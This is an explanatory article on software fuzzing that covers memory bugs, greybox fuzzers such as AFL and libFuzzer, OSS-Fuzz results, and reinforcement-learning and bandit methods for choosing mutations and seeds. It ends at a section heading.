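# Deep reinforcement learning for fuzzing, and what AI-assisted bug finding can and cannot do

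## Memory bugs and how fuzzers find them

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on very large numbers of generated or altered inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin introduced the method around 1990. They fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, *Raise or Check?*, 2026). Fuzzers have since become one of the main ways to find security holes, especially in C and C++ code.

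Most fuzzers still rely on chance, guided by a few fixed rules. Since 2018, researchers have tried to replace some of those rules with learned ones, often through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. More recently, language models have started to write parts of the test setup and look for bugs by reading code. It is hard to judge what these methods add without knowing what an ordinary fuzzer already does and what kind of bug it catches best.

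### Buffer overflows and use-after-free

A program in C or C++ manages its own memory. It reserves a block of memory, writes to it and releases it when finished. The language does not check each access. A memory-safety bug is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch.

The textbook memory bug is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name, then copies the name from a file without checking its length. If the name is 40 bytes long, the first 16 bytes fill the buffer and the other 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That memory may be unused padding, in which case nothing visible happens. It may also hold another variable, such as a flag that records whether the user has logged in, or the address the processor returns to when the current function ends. Because the overflowing bytes come from the file, whoever wrote the file chooses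 the new value, and in the worst case can control what the machine does next.

Reading past the end of a buffer seems milder than writing past it, but it can be just as serious. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let strangers read memory that might contain passwords and keys. It exposed about 2 million web servers, according to figures in Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*.

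A use-after-free occurs when a program frees a block of memory but keeps its address, then later uses that address as if the block were still allocated. The manual for *AddressSanitizer*, a tool from the open-source compiler project LLVM, gives a minimal example in which a program allocates an array of 100 integers, frees it, and then returns one of its elements. In a larger program, other data may occupy the block by the time the program uses the old address. If an attacker can influence that data, the program treats the attacker's data as one of its own objects.

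Memory bugs are common and tend to be severe. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Imtiaz and colleagues of C and C++ projects, in which about 40% of vulnerabilities were memory-related. Those had an average severity of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the others.

### Bug, crash, vulnerability, exploit

People use the words "bug", "crash", "vulnerability" and "exploit" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion about what a tool found. A bug is an error in the code, whether or not anything ever triggers it. A crash is an event in which one run of the program stops abnormally. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to break a security property, such as by reading secret data or taking a service offline. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to the attacker's benefit.

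None of the four guarantees the next. The overflow into unused padding is a bug that causes no crash. One bug can also produce thousands of crashes, because many different inputs may trigger it, so a crash count means little until someone has sorted the crashes by cause. Many crashes also give an attacker nothing beyond the crash itself. Ding and colleagues, whose work Shirai and colleagues summarise, found that 52% of 23,907 bugs from one large fuzzing service mainly harmed availability, through crashes, timeouts or exhausted memory.

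A vulnerability can also prove impractical to exploit. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a flaw in Poppler, the library that displays PDF files on Ubuntu. Poppler used a 32-bit number to count the references to an object. After 2^32 increments, the count wraps round to zero, and the program can then free memory still in use. Kevin Backhouse, a researcher at GitHub, wrote a file that demonstrated this, but it took 12 hours to run, too long for a realistic attack. By contrast, when a colleague found a flaw in a document library called DjVuLibre, Backhouse turned it into a file that compromised an Ubuntu machine as soon as the user opened it.

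A fuzzer by itself produces crashes and the inputs that cause them. These are very useful because anyone can rerun an input to reproduce the crash. Determining whether a crash is a vulnerability and writing an exploit are later steps.

### One turn of the loop

Miller's random strings are an example of blackbox fuzzing, in which the tool sends inputs and observes only whether the program fails. Whitebox fuzzing, at the other extreme, analyses the program's code to construct inputs that reach particular places in it. Greybox fuzzing falls between the two and needs little extra computation. The compiler adds a few instructions to the target program (the program under test) that record which parts of the code each input executes, known as the input's coverage.

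Nearly all widely used fuzzers are greybox. The most influential is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. Its community-maintained successor, AFL++, began in 2019 and is a common baseline in research. This is roughly how AFL works on an image library that reads PNG files.

The user first supplies a few seeds, here small PNG files. AFL puts them in a queue and picks one. For each piece of code reached so far, it favors the input that gets there fastest and with the fewest bytes, and it often skips the rest. It then makes altered copies of the chosen seed, with more copies for seeds that run quickly and cover a lot of code.

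AFL then mutates the input. It first works through the file in order, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest possible integer. In the next stage, called "havoc", it makes between 2 and 128 random changes to the same input, overwriting bytes and deleting or duplicating blocks. If a whole pass through the queue yields nothing new, AFL cuts two inputs apart and joins a piece of one to a piece of the other.

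AFL runs the target program on each altered file and records which edges, or jumps from one block of code to the next, the program takes. It counts how often each edge is taken in a small shared table. AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on up to 128 or more), so running a loop six times instead of five makes no difference, but running it fifty times does. If a file produces a new edge, or a new range for a known edge, AFL adds it to the queue as a seed for further changes. If the file crashes or hangs the program, AFL saves it for a human to inspect. Otherwise AFL discards it. This process often repeats hundreds or thousands of times a second.

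AFL has no built-in knowledge of the PNG format. Zalewski's design notes, which survive as AFL++'s *Technical Details*, describe the tool as "a collection of hacks that have been tested in practice". It works anyway because it keeps inputs that make partial progress.

A toy program in the manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, another greybox fuzzer, makes the point well. The program crashes only on an input that begins with the three characters "HI!", and it checks them one after another. Blind guessing would hit the right three bytes once in 2^24 tries, or about 17 million. LibFuzzer started from nothing. It found inputs that reached new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the last event in its log before the crash is at run 1,832. (It had some extra help: by default libFuzzer also looks at the values that the program compares.)

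### Where chance fails

Suppose the program instead continues only if four bytes of the file equal one exact value, and it compares all four in a single step. A random value passes once in 2^32 (4,294,967,296) tries on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days, even if every mutation rewrites exactly those four bytes and leaves the rest of the file alone.

If the program had compared the bytes one at a time, each correct byte would have opened a new edge, and the fuzzer would have kept the input. At 256 tries per byte, finding all four would have taken 1,024 tries, or about one second, instead of 50 days. The difference is entirely due to feedback. With the single comparison, a value with three correct bytes takes the same edge as a value with none, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it.

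Engineers have found ways around some of these obstacles. A user can give the fuzzer a dictionary of magic values and keywords. The fuzzer can also intercept comparisons and copy the expected value into the input. LibFuzzer has an option that counts how many bits differ between the two sides of a comparison and treats certain new counts as new coverage, which lets it detect some partial progress. According to LLVM's documentation, this option can halve the speed and make the stored collection of inputs several times larger. Checksums are harder to handle. Each block of a PNG file carries a number computed from the block's contents, so almost any mutation invalidates it. Engineers usually disable the check in a special build for fuzzing. Concolic execution tackles the problem directly by recording branch conditions as formulas and solving them, but it needs far more computation per input.

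Some bugs involve no branch. GitHub gives the example of a small web server that divides by a number computed from a field in the request. If the field is exactly 4,312, the divisor is zero and the server crashes. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without hitting the value, so it missed the bug even though the code was fully covered.

These failures, and the loop itself, leave several decisions that a learning system might make better than AFL's fixed rules do:

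| Decision | How AFL settles it |
|---|---|
| Which seed to alter next | Prefers fast, short inputs that between them reach all the code seen so far |
| How much effort the seed gets | A score from its speed, its coverage and a few other properties |
| Which mutation to apply, and where | Mostly a random draw from a fixed list |
| Which path through the program to aim for | No aim; any new edge counts the same |

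Fuzzing suits machine learning in principle, because the fuzzer makes each choice a huge number of times and gets a numerical result within milliseconds. But that speed also makes it hard for a model to help. At 1,000 runs a second, a model that takes 10 milliseconds to choose a mutation uses the time of ten ordinary runs, so its choice has to be more useful than ten random ones.

### Sanitizers and harnesses

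Two other components strongly affect what a fuzzer finds, and neither has much to do with how sophisticated the search is.

The first is the sanitizer, which is instrumentation that makes the program stop and report when an error occurs. An overflow often does no visible damage, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss it. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for memory bugs, puts forbidden zones around each object and checks memory accesses as they happen. In the 16-byte example, the program would stop at the 17th byte. For a use-after-free, the report lists the line that made the bad access and the places where the program reserved and freed the memory.

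Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) measured an average slowdown of 73% with AddressSanitizer and used it to find over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. The LLVM project now gives the typical slowdown as 2x. The tool exits at the first error because later reports could be misleading once memory is corrupt. False alarms are rare and mostly come from one optional check. AddressSanitizer detects only memory errors, so it doesn't flag a program that computes the wrong total or lets the wrong user in. Other sanitizers cover undefined arithmetic and uninitialised memory, but no general-purpose tool detects mistakes in a program's logic.

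The harness matters at least as much. Fuzzers produce strings of bytes, but a library's functions must be called in a certain order with certain data structures. A small program called a harness, or fuzz target, connects the two. For libFuzzer, it is a single function that receives an array of bytes and its length. In the example from *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), the harness for the image library libpng loads and processes the bytes as a PNG file. A good harness runs fast, accepts any input, however malformed, and always does the same thing with the same bytes.

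A fuzzer can't test code that its harness never calls, however good the seeds and mutations are. A study by Gao and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, traced 61.7% of the obstacles that stop coverage from growing to the design of the harness. Harnesses can also become less effective over time. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) followed 342 C and C++ projects over several years. On average, coverage held up surprisingly well, even where nobody had updated the harness, but some projects did badly. The data-transfer tool curl was fuzzed ineffectively for about a year, from late 2022 to early 2024, because OpenSSL, on which it depended, no longer built. Some of curl's harnesses still worked, so fuzzing never stopped completely.

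### OSS-Fuzz and its record

The best evidence on what conventional fuzzing achieves comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. Maintainers contribute harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz builds each project once a day by default and fuzzes it on a distributed system called ClusterFuzz, using libFuzzer, AFL++ or Honggfuzz together with sanitizers. LibFuzzer is the default, and Shirai and colleagues found that more than 99% of projects use it.

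When ClusterFuzz finds a crash, it automatically files a report. It also finds when the bug was introduced by testing a version halfway between one that crashes and an older one that does not, then repeatedly halving the interval. Reports stay private until a fix exists or 90 days have passed. Projects can also have each code change fuzzed, typically for 10 minutes, before it is merged.

Five months after Google launched OSS-Fuzz, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported that the service covered 47 projects, processed 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to the latest tally on its page, the service had contributed to finding and fixing more than 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 projects that August. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram,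 2026) puts the false-positive rate of traditional fuzzing near zero, and gives that as one reason Google still considers it vital alongside AI agents that scan code.

Fuzzing finds bugs most often when a project first starts using it. In a study of 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, Shirai and colleagues reported that the first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at a median of about 2%. The early sessions clear a backlog of existing bugs, and later ones keep finding a few more, partly because developers keep adding new code.

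How long a bug survives is less clear. According to Kato and colleagues, Keller and colleagues found a median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its fix, although developers usually needed only about 2 days to fix it once they had the report. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes before detection. Yet Ding and colleagues found a median of 5 days from introduction to detection. The most likely explanation is that Ding and colleagues measured regressions, which are new bugs in code the fuzzer already reached, and that bugs in code that is harder to reach last far longer.

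A lot of code is harder for fuzzers to reach. In August 2023 Google said that OSS-Fuzz covered around 30% of a project's code on average, and it does not seem to have published a newer figure. Coverage varies widely between projects. GitHub lists 93% for the compression library bzip2, about 60% for Poppler and about 19% for GStreamer, which handles video and audio on many Linux desktops. GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher examined it in December 2024 and found 29 new vulnerabilities. It had two active harnesses, compared with 139 for OpenSSL.

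That comparison suggests that much of the remaining gain lies in adding harnesses. Google pointed to research indicating that this is the most effective way to raise coverage, and in 2023 writing harnesses was one of the few steps that people still did by hand.

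## Using a Q-network to choose mutations

AFL and libFuzzer choose most of their mutations by a random draw that depends little on the input. The draw doesn't distinguish between deleting eight bytes from a file's header, which often makes the file unreadable, and deleting eight bytes from its body, which may do little harm. In 2018 two groups independently replaced the draw with a neural network that takes the input and predicts which mutation will be useful. Both used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that had become well known a few years earlier for learning to play Atari games.

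### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action, which may change the state, and receives a numerical reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. In fuzzing, the state might be the bytes of the current input, the action a mutation, and the reward the amount of code that the mutated input executes. The agent receives rewards only for the mutations it tries and is not told which mutation would have been best.

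The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, and it counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if one step later and about 3.5 if ten steps later. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no reason to plan and the task becomes a bandit problem.

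Later rewards could matter a lot in fuzzing. In the toy program that crashes on "HI!", a mutation that produces the "H" uncovers one small piece of code, and so might a mutation that leads to a dead end. The "H" is more useful because it makes "HI" easy to find. An agent that considers only immediate rewards can't tell the two mutations apart, but one that also considers later rewards could in principle learn the difference.

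### The Q-learning update

Q(s, a) stands for the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew Q exactly would just take the action with the highest value. In practice it starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α scales each correction.

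Suppose the agent's estimate for deleting some bytes is 2. It deletes them, receives a reward of 5, and reaches a state where the best available action has an estimated value of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent calculates a value of 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 from this one experience, which is 5.7 above its old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 2 + 0.57 = 2.57. If the same thing happened again, the estimate would rise to about 3.08. The steps are small because any single reward may be partly luck. The 3 is also an estimate, so any error in it spreads to the estimates for the states that lead there.

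A small problem needs only a table with one entry for each state and action. But 32 bytes can take 2^256 different values, so no table will do for fuzzing. A Q-network is a neural network that takes the state as input and gives an estimated value for every action. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared error

L = (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

which is 5.7², or 32.49, in the example. Because all states share the same weights, correcting the estimate for one piece of a file also changes the estimates for others. This lets the network handle bytes it has never seen, if similar bytes call for similar mutations.

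The agent also has to try actions with low estimated values, or it would never correct an early estimate that was too low. The usual solution is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Training often starts with a high ε and lowers it gradually.

### Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing

*Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, 2018) compared choosing a mutation to choosing a move in chess or Go, reasoning that a best strategy may exist but nobody knows it, so the fuzzer has to play many games. The paper described its prototype as the first fuzzer to learn high-reward mutations by reinforcement learning. *A systematic review of fuzzing based on machine learning techniques* (2019) gives a similar account of the method's origin.

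The group first tried the prototype on the PDF parser in Microsoft's Edge browser, but training was slow, so they moved to smaller programs. All the published results come from fuzzing pdftotext, a command-line tool that extracts text from PDF files. The only seed was a 168-kilobyte PDF containing 101 objects, the units that make up a PDF.

At each step, the fuzzer picked a random position in the file and gave the network the 32 bytes there, about 1/5,000 of the file. The network then chose a mutation rule. It could flip random bits, delete the 32 bytes, shuffle them, or copy them elsewhere in the file. It could also shuffle segments of the surrounding PDF object or insert a string from a dictionary extracted from other files. Many of these rules are partly random, so the network chose the kind of change but not its exact details. The fuzzer ran pdftotext on the result, measured the reward,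 updated the network and restored the original PDF.

Böttinger and colleagues tried three rewards. The first was the number of distinct basic blocks that the program executed, where a basic block is a run of instructions with no branch in it. The second was running time, and the third was the sum of the two, rescaled so that each counted about equally. Running time is a reasonable reward because a parser tends to reject a broken file early, so a long run often means the file got further. Running time and coverage had a correlation of 0.48.

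For comparison, the group ran the same fuzzer with the network switched off, so it chose uniformly at random from the same mutation rules. After 1,000 mutated files, they compared the total reward from the last 500.

| Reward and setting | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|
| Blocks covered | 7.75% |
| Running time | 7% |
| Both combined | 11.3% |
| Running time, with 80 bytes visible instead of 32 | 3.1% |
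| Running time, on the unseen half of the file | 4.7% |

The 11.3% is for running time, which improved more when the reward also included coverage. Böttinger and colleagues suggested that the noise in the time measurements encouraged exploration while the coverage count kept the reward stable.

For the last row, they trained the network only on positions in the first half of the PDF, stopped training, and then tested it on the second half. If a network still does well on new bytes, its training can stop after a while, and the fuzzer can then skip the time-consuming measurement of coverage. The gain of 4.7% suggests that some of what the network learned carried over, though only from one half of a document to the other.

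In deep Q-learning, the agent normally stores past steps in a replay memory and keeps retraining on random samples of them. This made no measurable difference here, so the group turned it off.

Another failed experiment seems more important. The group originally planned to reward only blocks that no earlier input had reached, which is close to what AFL looks for, but this also brought no improvement. One likely reason is that the same mutation of the same bytes may produce a large reward the first time and none the second. The reward that worked counted every block an input reached, including blocks that every previous input had reached.

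An agent can score well on that measure without discovering anything, because it may only have learned which mutations do the least damage to a valid PDF. Böttinger and colleagues saw the same effect more favorably and described the learned policy as a kind of generalized grammar of the file format. Nearly valid inputs are useful to a fuzzer, which otherwise spends much of its time on files that the parser rejects at once. But AFL would have discarded an input that only repeated known coverage, no matter how much code it covered.

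The percentages are therefore weak evidence about finding bugs, because they measure reward and the evaluation includes no count of crashes or bugs. The baseline was a random choice from the same short list of mutation rules, applied to one file, rather than AFL with its queue of seeds. The test was also very small, since a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second would get through the 1,000 mutated files in about one second.

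The result was also sensitive to details of the network. The coverage gain was 7.75% with one common activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) and 1.3% with another. The group tried six and kept the best, so the headline figure is probably somewhat inflated. They called their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

### How much is there to plan?

The prototype restored the original PDF after every mutation, so it may not have needed Q-learning. The term γ max Q(s′, a′) credits an action for the good states it leads to, but here every step began with the same file and a new random position, whatever the agent had done before.

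The expected value of the next state is then the same for every action. Call it C. For any piece of the file, the true values are

Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward of a + γC

and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which one is best. An agent that plans perfectly and an agent that considers only the next reward would choose the same mutations. In other words, this is a bandit problem in which the agent gets to see some bytes before it chooses.

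Planning may even have made learning harder. With a discount factor of 0.9, γC is nine times the average reward of the best mutation, so the network would have to detect small differences between actions on top of a large number that is the same for all of them. If the update instead used the mutated bytes as the next state, it would count expected rewards from follow-up mutations that the reset prevented. The algorithm of Böttinger and colleagues allows less frequent resets, but their experiments tested whether a network can recognize useful patterns in bytes, not whether it can plan.

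That leaves open whether planning would help in a fuzzer that let changes build up. The best evidence comes from *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025), which studied whether the order of mutations matters. AFL++ normally applies 2 to 16 mutations to a seed before running the program, choosing each one independently from a list of 32. The researchers limited AFL++ to two mutations at a time, made all 32 equally likely, and ran the fuzzer 20 times on each of 13 programs. For every ordered pair of mutations, they counted the inputs that reached new code.

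On some programs, the combination of mutations mattered a lot. For a JSON parser, a statistical model that scored the first and second mutations separately explained 63% of the variation in the counts. Adding a score for each pair raised this to 85%. For the database SQLite, the figure rose only from 35% to 38%, and nearly all of that gain disappeared after correcting for the larger number of parameters.

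Kitsios and colleagues then built a fuzzer, MuoFuzz, that learns how likely each mutation is to succeed after the one before it. On 10 of the 13 programs, it covered more code than both AFL++ and a version of AFL++ that tunes each mutation's probability separately. On a second benchmark, of known bugs, it found four that AFL++ missed.

So planning a sequence of mutations can help, at least on some programs, but MuoFuzz does this with a 32 × 32 table of probabilities and no neural network. When Kitsios and colleagues tried longer sequences of three mutations, most triples never produced new coverage during training, so the fuzzer had too little data to learn from. A Q-network could in theory fill such gaps by generalizing from similar cases, but none of these studies has shown that it does.

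Other researchers have deliberately dropped planning. In *Clutch Control*, Foley, Maffeis and colleagues (2025) use a bandit to decide where to mutate JavaScript test cases, because the feedback is immediate and they need to call the network only once per test. Watkins (2026) uses simpler bandits to pick mutations when fuzzing network protocols.

In the 2018 experiments, the position of each mutation was random. In *Rainfuzz*, Binosi, Rullo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system that predicts which bytes of an input are most worth changing.

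### Microseconds and milliseconds

A Q-network has to choose mutations well enough to make up for the time it takes to run. In *FuzzerGym*, Drozd and Wagner (2018) measured libFuzzer on the image library libpng at 112,295 tests a second, sustained for 400 seconds, or about 9 microseconds per test. Evaluating a deep Q-network takes milliseconds. Waiting just one millisecond for each decision would slow libFuzzer by a factor of more than 100.

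Speeds over a full day are lower, often around 10,000 tests a second, but the same wait would still reduce them by a factor of 11. Larger models slow fuzzing even more. *FuzzPilot* (2026) reports that AFL++ performs roughly 13,000 runs a second on a small JSON parser, and calculates that a language model taking 100 milliseconds per mutation would cut this by three orders of magnitude.

Drozd and Wagner, at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics center, objected mainly that the experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* gave the network and the random baseline the same number of mutations, without counting the time the network took to choose them. They argued that a fair test gives both sides the same amount of time. They also thought it fairly easy to beat random selection per mutation, and of little practical use if the fuzzer then does worse than random selection in the same amount of time.

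FuzzerGym lets libFuzzer run without waiting for the network. It keeps a fixed-size list of mutations, arranged as a ring, and libFuzzer goes round the ring applying each mutation in turn. Meanwhile, the network takes a recent input, chooses a mutation for it, and overwrites the oldest entry. If no new choice is ready, libFuzzer reuses the old ones. The idea comes from Atari-playing programs, which often choose a move only every few frames and repeat it in between.

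This keeps the speed but makes learning harder, because the network sees only a small sample of the inputs, and the rewards arrive late and mixed up with the effects of other mutations. Drozd and Wagner added two things to cope with this. One was an LSTM, a memory layer that carries forward information from earlier observations.

The other was double Q-learning, which corrects the ordinary update's bias toward overestimating values. Suppose three actions are each worth 3, but the network's noisy estimates are 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary update uses the maximum, 4, which is too high, and passes the error on to earlier states. Double Q-learning uses one set of weights to pick the best action and another to estimate its value, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't automatically inflate the result.

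FuzzerGym's network takes the whole input, up to 4,096 bytes, as 32,768 bits. Bits worked substantially better than byte values in early trials, perhaps because many bytes in a file hold flags or codes rather than quantities. The actions are libFuzzer's own 13 mutations. The reward is the number of additional lines of code covered, so it counts only new coverage, unlike the reward that worked for Böttinger and colleagues. FuzzerGym also uses a replay memory that holds up to 50,000 past steps. Rewarding only new coverage and using replay memory had both failed in the PDF experiment. Drozd and Wagner didn't test them one at a time, so it's hard to say whether they helped here or merely did no harm.

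### What FuzzerGym achieved

Drozd and Wagner trained the network on a single function, which decompresses images in the libjpeg library. Starting from almost nothing, libFuzzer usually got stuck at 327 lines of coverage until it produced a valid JPEG header, which took 60 to 90 million tests. Short training runs ended before this happened, so agents trained on them learned only to collect the easy coverage quickly. The final training therefore consisted of three episodes of 10,000 seconds each, about eight hours in total, and the fuzzer got past 327 lines in two of them.

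They then froze the network and compared FuzzerGym with ordinary libFuzzer on five programs. Each fuzzer ran 25 times on each program, for 24 hours per run, starting from a single one-byte seed. The figures are lines of code covered.

| Program | libFuzzer, average | FuzzerGym, average | Change in average | libFuzzer, best run | FuzzerGym, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libjpeg (images) | 402.8 | 438.2 | +8.8% | 1,049 | 1,215 |
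| libpng (images) | 396.0 | 427.6 | +8.0% | 561 | 582 |
| BoringSSL (encryption) | 813.5 | 811.4 | −0.3% | 876 | 895 |
| RE2 (text patterns) | 2,114.6 | 2,182.4 | +3.2% | 2,173 | 2,216 |
| SQLite (database) | 858.0 | 970.4 | +13.1% | 905 | 2,209 |

This is much better evidence than the PDF experiment. The baseline is a fuzzer that people use, both fuzzers had equal time, and 25 repetitions are enough to see how much the results vary. FuzzerGym had the higher average on four of the five programs and the best single run on all five. Drozd and Wagner also gave libFuzzer extra attempts, up to a total of 127 runs on libjpeg and 772 on libpng, but it did not match FuzzerGym's best result on any program.

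Most of FuzzerGym's advantage in average coverage on SQLite comes from two runs. Those runs reached 1,735 and 2,209 lines, while 24 of libFuzzer's 25 runs got stuck at the same 856. Without its two best runs, FuzzerGym's average would drop from 970 to about 883, only 3% above libFuzzer's. Rare breakthroughs are valuable in fuzzing because one good run can supply seeds for later ones, but two in 25 runs are too few to estimate reliably how often they happen. The RE2 result looks less dramatic but is more consistent, with 22 of FuzzerGym's 25 runs beating libFuzzer's best.

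It is also surprising that training on JPEG images helped with regular expressions and SQL queries. A plausible explanation is that the network learned a better general mix of mutations, since it can hardly have learned anything about SQL from libjpeg. Drozd and Wagner observed that mutations that lengthen the input tend to do best at the start, when some code is still easy to reach, while others, such as combining two inputs or inserting values from recent comparisons, matter more later.

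libFuzzer may apply a mutation stored in the ring to many inputs other than the one it was chosen for. This also suggests that the gain may come mostly from the overall mix of mutations rather than from matching mutations to inputs. If so, a fuzzer could draw at random from the same mix and do about as well without a network. The comparison with libFuzzer's uniform draw can't rule this out.

The almost empty starting point probably matters too. Without useful seeds, a fuzzer spends much of its effort getting past the first checks, such as by producing a valid image header, and FuzzerGym seemed especially good at that. A team that supplies real JPEG files starts with inputs that already pass those checks. On BoringSSL, FuzzerGym did slightly better than libFuzzer at the first plateau but worse at the next, so its advantage might not persist at later obstacles.

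FuzzerGym's results concern coverage. Drozd and Wagner did not count bugs, and they acknowledged that "reaching the dragon's lair (coverage) is not the same as slaying the dragon". A different reward function could reward the agent for each error that a sanitizer detects. It would need a rule for weighing a bug against a new line of code, and the agent would learn only about the kinds of error that sanitizers recognize.

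### Later Q-learning fuzzers

Later designs tried to let the agent build on its earlier changes. *A Coverage-guided Fuzzing Method for Automatic Software Vulnerability Detection* (Pham, Hien and colleagues, 2024) uses deep Q-learning with coverage as the reward, and its agent creates a sequence of mutations at several levels of the input. With a sequence, the discounted term can at least affect what the agent learns. Pham, Hien and colleagues also add simple rules for choosing and scheduling seeds, because they found that fuzzers based on reinforcement learning strike a poor balance between repeating what has worked and trying something new.

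Pham and colleagues compared their fuzzer with other fuzzers on a range of real programs and reported a "notable enhancement" in coverage, number of paths discovered and execution speed. The gain in speed is unexpected because the fuzzer has to run a neural network. It may come from the scheduling rules, since seeds that run faster allow more tests. A comparison with outside tools can't separate the contribution of the Q-network from that of the scheduling or the new mutation scheme, so the result is stronger evidence for the fuzzer as a whole than for Q-learning.

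A baseline can be weaker than the tool it is named after. *FuzzBoost*, which uses reinforcement learning to test compilers, started from programs in GCC's test suite and achieved more coverage than a baseline "used in the system AFL". That baseline was AFL's uniformly random choice of mutations. Most of AFL's strength comes from its seed queue and its speed, so beating this one component doesn't show that FuzzBoost would beat AFL as a whole.

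In a master's thesis at the Indian Institute of Science, Malakar trained an agent to choose mutations that would steer a program to a particular location in its code. On simple artificial programs, the agent needed fewer mutations than AFL or AFLGo, a version of AFL designed for this task. On more complex programs the results were mixed, and on real-world programs the agent never found an input that reached the target. Counting mutations instead of time also favors an agent that takes longer to choose each one.

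The speed problem should be less severe where each test is slow anyway, as may be the case for operating-system kernels. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Input Scheduling for Kernel Fuzzing* (2026) describes an agent that learns both the order of mutations and which seeds to prefer. On version 5.10 of the Linux kernel, the agent triggered 22% more unique crashes than AFL-style scheduling and found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, while throughput stayed within 85% of the baseline. Because the agent controlled both decisions at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

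## Learning which inputs to work on and which code to aim at

A fuzzer picks a mutation for every run, but it picks a new seed only after trying a batch of mutations on the last one. A model that takes a few milliseconds to choose a seed therefore slows the fuzzer very little. But the model also has fewer results to learn from.

Seed scheduling means choosing which seed to alter next and how many altered copies to make of it (the seed's "energy"). Researchers have mostly treated it as a bandit problem, in which only the immediate reward counts. A recent attempt to plan further ahead did worse than AFL++'s fixed rules, but planning has worked better in a fuzzer that aims at one chosen piece of code.

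### Productive seeds and untried ones

Suppose a fuzzer's queue contains one seed that has led to new code in 10 of its 100 rounds, and another that the fuzzer has never used. The first is the safe choice. The second could be much better or useless, and the fuzzer can only find out by spending time on it. If the fuzzer always exploits its best seed, it may keep testing the same part of the program, but if it always explores, it wastes most of its time on seeds that lead to no new code.

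The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, since a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has the same problem.

Thompson sampling is a simple solution. For each seed, the scheduler draws a random number

θ ~ Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses)

and then picks the seed with the highest draw. The Beta distribution is a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1. It is wide when the scheduler has seen few results and narrows as results come in.

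The seed with 10 hits and 90 misses gets draws mostly between 5% and 17%. For the untried seed, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the scheduler picks it over the first seed about 89% of the time. If its first 20 tries all fail, that chance falls to 11%, and after 50 failures it is about 1%. A rule based only on past success rates would have dropped the seed after its first miss, even though a seed with a true success rate of 10% misses on its first try 90% of the time.

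EcoFuzz (2020), an early step in this direction, uses an adversarial bandit, which allows for odds that change over time. AFL-HIER (2021) groups seeds into clusters at several levels of detail and chooses among them with UCB1, a rule that raises the score of options the fuzzer has rarely tried. Each has two settings that someone must choose before fuzzing starts, and good values probably differ between programs.

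Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023) aimed to remove those settings in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*. Their T-Scheduler uses Thompson sampling and counts hits and misses for each edge in the program instead of each seed. An input that reaches new code adds a hit to every edge it passes through, and any other input adds a miss. T-Scheduler then draws a random score for each edge based on its counts and fuzzes AFL++'s favored input for the edge with the highest score. A second random factor lowers the scores of edges that already have many hits, so the fuzzer doesn't keep returning to the same few inputs.

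Luo and colleagues tested T-Scheduler on Magma, a benchmark of real programs with known bugs put back into them. Over ten 72-hour runs, the best of T-Scheduler's three versions found 477 bugs, counting a bug once for each run that found it. The other two versions found 468 each. The best of AFL++'s eight fixed schedules found 472, half a bug fewer per run than T-Scheduler's best, so the two are roughly tied. But AFL++'s worst schedule found 393, so a scheduler that does well without tuning is still useful.

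More elaborate learning doesn't necessarily help. Luo and colleagues also found that AFL-HIER had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s ordinary scheduler, and its results were no better.

### A planner that lost to AFL++

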